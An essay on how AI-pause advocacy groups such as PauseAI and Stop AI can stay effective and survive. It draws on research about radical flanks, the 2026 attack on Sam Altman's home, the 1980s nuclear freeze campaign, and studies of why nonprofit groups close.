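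In experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), 2,772 people read about groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more if they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not produce this effect.

A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned about 1,400 people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, whose overall support rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The increase was small, and a UN climate summit held at the same time may have contributed to it. The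 survey found no clear rise in support for climate policies, which are the moderates' ultimate goal.

However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that people became less supportive of a movement after reading about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, because they identified less with the protesters. This is consistent with the later experiments, since radicals can lose support while a moderate group gains from the contrast.

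Violence has a worse record. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a government or win independence. Campaigns with an armed movement alongside them were no more likely to succeed than those without one, and they tended to attract fewer participants, which probably reduced their chances. These campaigns mostly faced governments far more repressive than those AI advocates usually deal with, but fear of being associated with violence would probably discourage volunteers anywhere.

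For AI groups, much depends on whether the public can tell moderates from radicals. Participants in the experiments read about two clearly separate groups, but most people have never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, and the two names suggest similar groups.

### After the attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Fortune reported that journalists soon found his messages on PauseAI's Discord server, including one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

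PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI disclosed that he had joined its server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. He had never held a role. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said the server was public, belonged to the global organization, and was separate from her group's organizing channels. She was on her way to her group's lobbying conference in Washington, and spent part of a week meant for meetings with Congress answering questions about him.

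He had joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After being told firmly that it would, he stopped posting, several months before the attack. Stop AI was already under scrutiny because OpenAI had locked down its offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat by Sam Kirchner, a Stop AI co-founder whom the group says it removed that year. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because it gives people an alternative to violence.

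Critics disagreed about how much responsibility the groups bore. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed them, told Fortune that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought ignoring public concerns could itself feed resentment. One suspect is too little evidence to settle the question, and nobody knows how many frightened people such groups have steered toward peaceful work.

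The statement that he was never a member was probably true but hard to explain. Anyone could join the server in a minute, and to an outsider, someone who posts there for two years looks like a member. PauseAI also began on an open server, and many volunteers find it that way, so closing the server would keep out recruits as well as the occasional dangerous visitor.

It is safer to keep the public chat open but require a conversation and a signed code of conduct before anyone joins an organizing channel or speaks for the group. The group can then say exactly who is a member. Moderators should keep records, as both groups evidently did, and agree in advance when to contact the police. They also need a plan for someone who asks about violence without threatening it. Stop AI's answer kept such talk off its forum, but it also ended the group's contact with the man who asked. A trained moderator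 could have replied privately, asked why he wanted to know, and decided whether to warn someone.

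## Lasting through defeat, partial victory and falling attention

Most advocacy groups shrink slowly, after a lost vote, a partial victory or a long stretch without news, though a scandal can damage one in a week. The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons went through defeat, partial victory and falling attention in the 1980s. It is the closest precedent for today's campaigns to pause or freeze AI, and scholars still disagree about how much it achieved.

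### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, the defense researcher Randall Forsberg urged a meeting of peace groups to demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons, rather than the United States alone. Forsberg argued that most Americans would then agree with them. The following April, Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

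Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the plan that Forsberg and a colleague drew up for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organizations, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. But activists in western Massachusetts dismayed the national leaders by putting the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in nearly every town that voted, in districts that also chose Ronald Reagan for president.

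The organizers tried hard to look mainstream. They turned down East Coast peace groups that offered to house the campaign, and set up their headquarters in St. Louis instead. Volunteers took freeze resolutions to their own churches, unions and city councils, and by mid-1982 they were active in three-quarters of congressional districts. That March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported the freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people gathered in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states that fall and passed in nine.

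By then the campaign had lost control of its timetable. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, long before local groups were ready for a fight in Congress. Cortright (2024) recounts in *Peace Movements and Policy* how lawmakers added qualifications until the text had grown from 16 lines to 152. The movement had asked for an immediate halt, but the resolution let the president decide "when and how" to seek one. Leon Panetta, then a congressman, told his colleagues that hawks and doves could both read it however they liked. The House passed it by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983 and the Senate rejected its own version, but neither version would have bound the president.

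In 1984 every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze. Thousands of volunteers worked for the nominee, Walter Mondale, who lost 49 states to Reagan. News coverage had fallen quickly after 1983, and foundations were cutting their grants. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) reports that a national directory listed 8,800 peace groups in 1986 and 7,700 a year later. In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, an older group that had campaigned against atomic tests. The combined organization later became Peace Action.

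The merger made sense because SANE had lobbyists and a growing membership, while the freeze campaign had local groups across the country. It also worked, at least in the sense that the merged group, Peace Action, survived. In 2010, Wittner still called it the largest grassroots peace organization in the United States.

### Did the freeze fail?

The political scientist David Meyer blames American institutions for much of the decline. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he argues that the US government handles dissent by spreading power among many offices, as James Madison intended. Activists can easily find a committee that will hear them or a candidate who will take up their slogan, but this access seldom gives them control of policy. It also splits the movement, drawing some activists into routine politics and leaving others on the margins. In a later work, *How to Save the World*, Meyer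 adds that protest fades once a government looks capable of managing a problem, even if it hasn't solved it.

Wittner is more impressed by what the movement won. In April 1982, weeks after the senators announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, met often with Western disarmament leaders and followed some of their advice. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Wittner argues that the freeze had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s.

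Reagan changed his tone well before Gorbachev took power, which supports Wittner's account of that change. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, also told Wittner that the White House had feared the freeze campaign would cost it support in Congress and perhaps the 1984 election. The treaties are harder to credit to the movement. Talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power, and he had his own reasons to negotiate, including a failing economy and a sincere dislike of nuclear weapons. The campaign probably made a deal more attractive to Reagan, but it could not have produced one without a willing Soviet leader.

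Meyer and Wittner disagree less than they appear to in this summary, because Meyer mainly explains what happened to the movement and Wittner what happened to the weapons. In *Froze and reversed the arms race*, a 2026 post on the blog Politics Outdoors, Meyer says the outcome was both less and more than most activists had imagined possible.

Institutions were only one cause of the decline. Pam Solo, a member of the Freeze Campaign's senior staff, blamed power struggles, poor internal communication and too many activities with too little direction. A better-run campaign might have kept more of its volunteers after 1984.

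The best argument for durability is what happened after the public lost interest. Cortright, who directed SANE in those years and so has a stake in the story, describes two narrower campaigns. In the first, SANE and its allies lobbied against the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. The government had planned to build 200, and by 1985 Congress had cut the number to 50. The second campaign opposed nuclear testing. Activists in Oregon persuaded a local legislator, Mike Kopetski, to run for Congress, helped him win in 1990, and then lobbied for his bill to halt tests for a year. Congress approved a moratorium in 1992, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since.

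The end of the Cold War made that vote much easier. But ten years after the march in New York, someone still had to have a bill ready and be able to get voters to call about it.

### What AI advocates take from the freeze

In 2026 the nuclear freeze became a popular model for AI campaigns, including Irreplaceable's October walkout. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends copying the freeze's demand, which was simple, ambitious and the same for both superpowers. Earlier peace campaigns had often opposed a single weapon on technical grounds that most people found hard to follow, but almost anyone could understand "stop on both sides." The demand brought together retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, unions and people who wanted a balanced budget, and the Catholic bishops gave it moral weight.

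The comparison fails in several ways. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons and could have stopped building them by giving an order. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and their customers and investors would lose money in a freeze. Governments could count missile silos from satellites and detect large underground explosions with seismographs. A data center training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the building or the chips.

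Another difference is that Forsberg's proposal would have kept the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal, while an AI freeze would preserve whatever lead one country had at the start. The country behind would therefore have a reason to refuse or cheat.

AI advocates do have one advantage. Meyer points out that state and local officials have no control over nuclear weapons, so the votes of 1982 could only express an opinion. States can pass binding AI laws, and towns can refuse a data center. An AI federation can therefore win state laws while Congress is deadlocked, which gives its members a reason to stay.

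Advocates should also prepare for a popular demand to turn into a vague bill. For example, a resolution urging the president to seek a pause when conditions allow would let hundreds of lawmakers claim to support a pause. Before the first sponsor comes forward, a group could publish the shortest text it would accept, including a start date and the agency that would enforce it. The group could then more easily explain to volunteers why a vote for a vaguer bill isn't the victory it appears to be.

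### Which groups close

Colwell and Bond's data show that, of the peace groups that replied to a 1988 survey, 22 percent had closed, stopped working on peace or were presumed closed by 1992, as the Cold War ended. Colwell had surveyed every group in the directory with a budget of at least $30,000 and a random 5 percent of the rest, leaving out foundations, publications and similar bodies. Of the 411 groups that replied, 57 had closed or stopped working on peace by 1992. Researchers could not reach another 33 by mail or telephone and presumed they had closed.

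That average combines very different rates for small and large groups. In the smaller-budget sample, 51 of 139 groups (37 percent) had gone, compared with 39 of 272 (14 percent) in the larger-budget sample. Because the directory listed about 7,200 small groups and fewer than 500 large ones, probably close to 35 percent of all the groups it covered had gone within four years.

In 1995, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used the same surveys to study why some groups closed. Groups were more likely to close if they were small, were past their first few years but not yet established, or had little legitimacy (acceptance by outsiders as a proper organization). Small local groups tended to close if they lacked a minimum of money and formal structure, while national groups did better if they worked on peace broadly and avoided affiliations that damaged their reputation.

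The finding about age suggests that a new group is less likely to fold at first, while its founders still have enthusiasm and perhaps some savings, and that the risk rises when both run low. PauseAI and many of its chapters are now at about the age when that risk rises.

Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, reports two more of Edwards and Marullo's results. Peace groups that lobbied state or local government were less likely to close, while those involved in party elections were more likely to. Among small local groups, moderately professionalized ones closed more often than those run entirely by volunteers. This may be because a group with a half-time employee has to raise a salary every month but still depends on volunteers for most of the work.

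Of the 177 environmental groups Kim studied in North Carolina, 35 (20 percent) became inactive over seven years. The factors that predicted closure were very different for volunteer groups and groups with paid staff, so advice that helps one kind may not help the other.

Frank Weed's 1991 study of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) is especially relevant to federations. Local chapters were often led by women who had lost a relative in a crash. Weed found that chapters were more likely to close if the central office strongly influenced their work, and thought this was because local leaders knew local circumstances better. But the central office may have stepped in mainly where chapters were already failing. *Strategy Matters*, another study of MADD chapters, found that chapters were more likely to survive if their leaders had strong ties to each other before the chapter began, though only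 in chapters that didn't concentrate on helping victims.

Walker and McCarthy (2010), in *Legitimacy, Strategy, and Resources in the Survival of Community-Based Organizations*, followed groups in low- and moderate-income communities from 1990 to 2004. According to Kim's summary, the number of paid staff made no clear difference to survival. Groups were more likely to survive if they held public meetings where officials had to answer residents' questions, and there was some evidence that belonging to a wider organizing network helped. Such meetings may help a group survive by giving members a visible result and officials a reason to take the group seriously, though a group that can get an official to attend is probably healthy already.

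None of these studies could assign budgets or structures at random, so they can't show that copying the survivors would save a weak group. Their most consistent finding is that small size puts a group at risk. The evidence that hiring staff protects a group is much weaker.

### The arithmetic of survival

Small differences in the yearly risk of closure lead to large differences in survival over a long campaign. At a 5 percent yearly risk, 36 percent of groups remain after twenty years, compared with 12 percent at a 10 percent risk. The table compares these rates with the surveys, assuming that each group's risk stayed constant.

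| | Yearly risk of closure | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina environmental groups | 3.1% | 73% | 53% |
| Larger peace groups | 3.8% | 68% | 46% |
| Example | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| Example | 10% | 35% | 12% |
| Smaller peace groups | 10.8% | 32% | 10% |

The assumption probably overstates the risk of closing for groups that survive their early years, since that risk tends to fall with age. The figures for peace groups also come from an unusually bad period. Even so, if someone funds ten small, separate AI groups in 2026, it would not be surprising if only one or two still existed in 2046.

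A federation can outlive its chapters if it keeps founding new ones. A federation with 50 chapters that loses 15 percent of them each year must found seven or eight a year to stay at 50. If it founds none, it will have about 22 chapters after five years and 10 after ten. To reach 100 chapters in ten years, it must found about 17 a year.

Saving a chapter often takes less work than founding one. If help from neighboring chapters cut the yearly loss from 15 to 10 percent, the federation could stay at 50 chapters by founding five a year instead of seven or eight. That would free a good part of an organizer's time.

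Chapters also tend to close around the same time, because they depend on the same news and often the same donors. If the federation lost 20 of its 50 chapters in one bad year and then went back to founding seven or eight a year, it would take more than eight years to reach 45 again. A group that expects such a year should keep some money for founding chapters afterward, when donors may be hardest to find.

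### Surviving in abeyance

American women won the vote in 1920, but mass feminist activism did not return until the 1960s. In a 1989 article, the sociologist Verta Taylor used archives and interviews to show that the National Woman's Party kept the movement going from 1945 into the 1960s with a small group of committed members. Taylor called this abeyance, a period in which a movement survives at low activity with little hope of winning soon.

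Taylor identified five features that helped the party last. Its members stayed for decades, and many had joined during the suffrage campaign. They were deeply committed to one aim, an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. The party admitted members selectively, and a few leaders made most of the decisions. It also had a close social life, centered on a house in Washington where some members lived, and these friendships gave women a reason to stay in years when Congress ignored them.

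When feminism revived, these women had contacts, political experience and a demand others could take up. In 1964, party members encouraged a Virginia congressman to add sex to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act. The National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1967.

The same features also kept the party small. Its members were mostly white, well-off and growing old, and they did little to recruit women unlike themselves. If the revival had come fifteen years later, few members might have been left to help. Taylor also studied only one case, in which the movement did revive. Other small, equally committed groups may have held on without ever seeing a revival.

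An AI group's knowledge would also go out of date while the group was in abeyance. The text of the Equal Rights Amendment could stay relevant for decades, but a bill that defines dangerous AI by the technology of 2026 might be useless by 2030. The core members would have to keep studying the subject and update their proposals every year. They could form friendships like the party's without its exclusiveness, for example by reserving a third of the places at an annual meeting for people who have joined in the past two years.

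### Finding a new aim after winning

Victory can also leave an organization without a purpose. In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt founded the polio charity later known as the March of Dimes. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, and in April 1955 researchers announced that a large trial had shown the vaccine to be effective. The charity still had thousands of local chapters, but polio was rapidly disappearing. In 1958 it announced that it would expand to birth defects and arthritis, and today it works on the health of mothers and babies.

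The change succeeded partly because volunteers who had raised money for research into one childhood disease could use the same skills to raise it for another. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the charity's volunteers in the 1950s, found that many already valued it as more than a polio organization.

The suffrage movement split over what to do after winning the vote. The National American Woman Suffrage Association, which had about two million members, became the League of Women Voters in 1920 to educate new voters and press for reforms. The League kept only a small fraction of those members, but it still exists. The more militant National Woman's Party campaigned for the Equal Rights Amendment. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) studies the two suffrage organizations through their periodicals from 1910 to 1930. It concludes that a group's response to a friendly or hostile climate depends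 on its internal dynamics, and that single-issue organizations react more quickly.

A group with a new aim can also survive without achieving much. Rollins (2005) spent two years studying the present-day Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had once enrolled 1 percent of American women. By the time of the study it was losing members and short of money, and Rollins describes it as persisting without performing. A donor who wants results might prefer such a group to close and give its remaining money to a more effective one.

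In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith found that after the Cold War, American peace groups moved away from bilateral ideas like the freeze and toward broader, more radical ones, which helped to keep committed activists but were less suited to attracting the public. Among the larger groups in Colwell and Bond's surveys, the share that called social justice a major goal rose from 55 percent in 1988 to 71 percent in 1992, and the share that called environmental protection a major goal rose from 21 to 40 percent. Some of this rise may have come from narrower groups closing or not replying.

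An AI group should choose its next aim before it wins, while most members are still active and can vote on it. If Congress passed a law requiring safety tests, the obvious next job would be to check whether the regulator enforced it and to defend the regulator's budget. This work would use the same volunteers and relationships with lawmakers. A campaign against another technology would mostly use the mailing list, and many people on it never agreed to support that cause. If few members want the new job, the group can pass its records and money to an ally and close.

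### A plan for quiet years

While a federation still has money and attention, it should decide how it will shrink. Leaders who wait for a crisis tend to protect what is closest to them, often the central office, and the chapters may learn about the cuts too late to prepare.

The things most worth keeping are hard to rebuild: experienced chapter leaders who know one another, relationships with lawmakers, the supporter list, and the legal right to the name and website. A yearly meeting, a monthly call and two visits a year to each important lawmaker would preserve most of them. Offices, advertising, frequent social media posts and launches in new cities are easier to restart, so they can be cut first.

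Suppose a caretaker budget includes $50,000 for one organizer, $20,000 for a yearly meeting, and $10,000 for the website, database and insurance. Dues from the 1,500 paying members in the earlier budget example could cover the $80,000 total.

The signs below are starting points that each group should adjust to fit its own records. The financial limits are the same as those for a grant-funded group.

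| Sign | Step |
|---|---|
| Volunteer applications stay below half the previous year's level for six months | Stop launching chapters in new places, and send organizers to help existing ones |
| A quarter of chapters have not met for three months | Merge neighboring chapters, and pair isolated leaders with a stronger chapter |
| Nine months of money remain | Stop hiring, end advertising and give up the office |
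| Four months of money remain | Move to the caretaker budget, and tell chapters what help will continue |
| A binding vote is on the calendar, or applications double within a month | Call former leaders, reopen dormant chapters and ask donors for emergency money |

Waiting six months before acting on a fall in applications keeps a group from cutting back after one slow summer. The last sign needs a faster response. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, and a caretaker staff of one could not have answered them. The federation should therefore keep a list of perhaps 50 former volunteers who have agreed to return in an emergency for two weeks. Someone should call them every year, ask whether they would still come, and replace those who say no.
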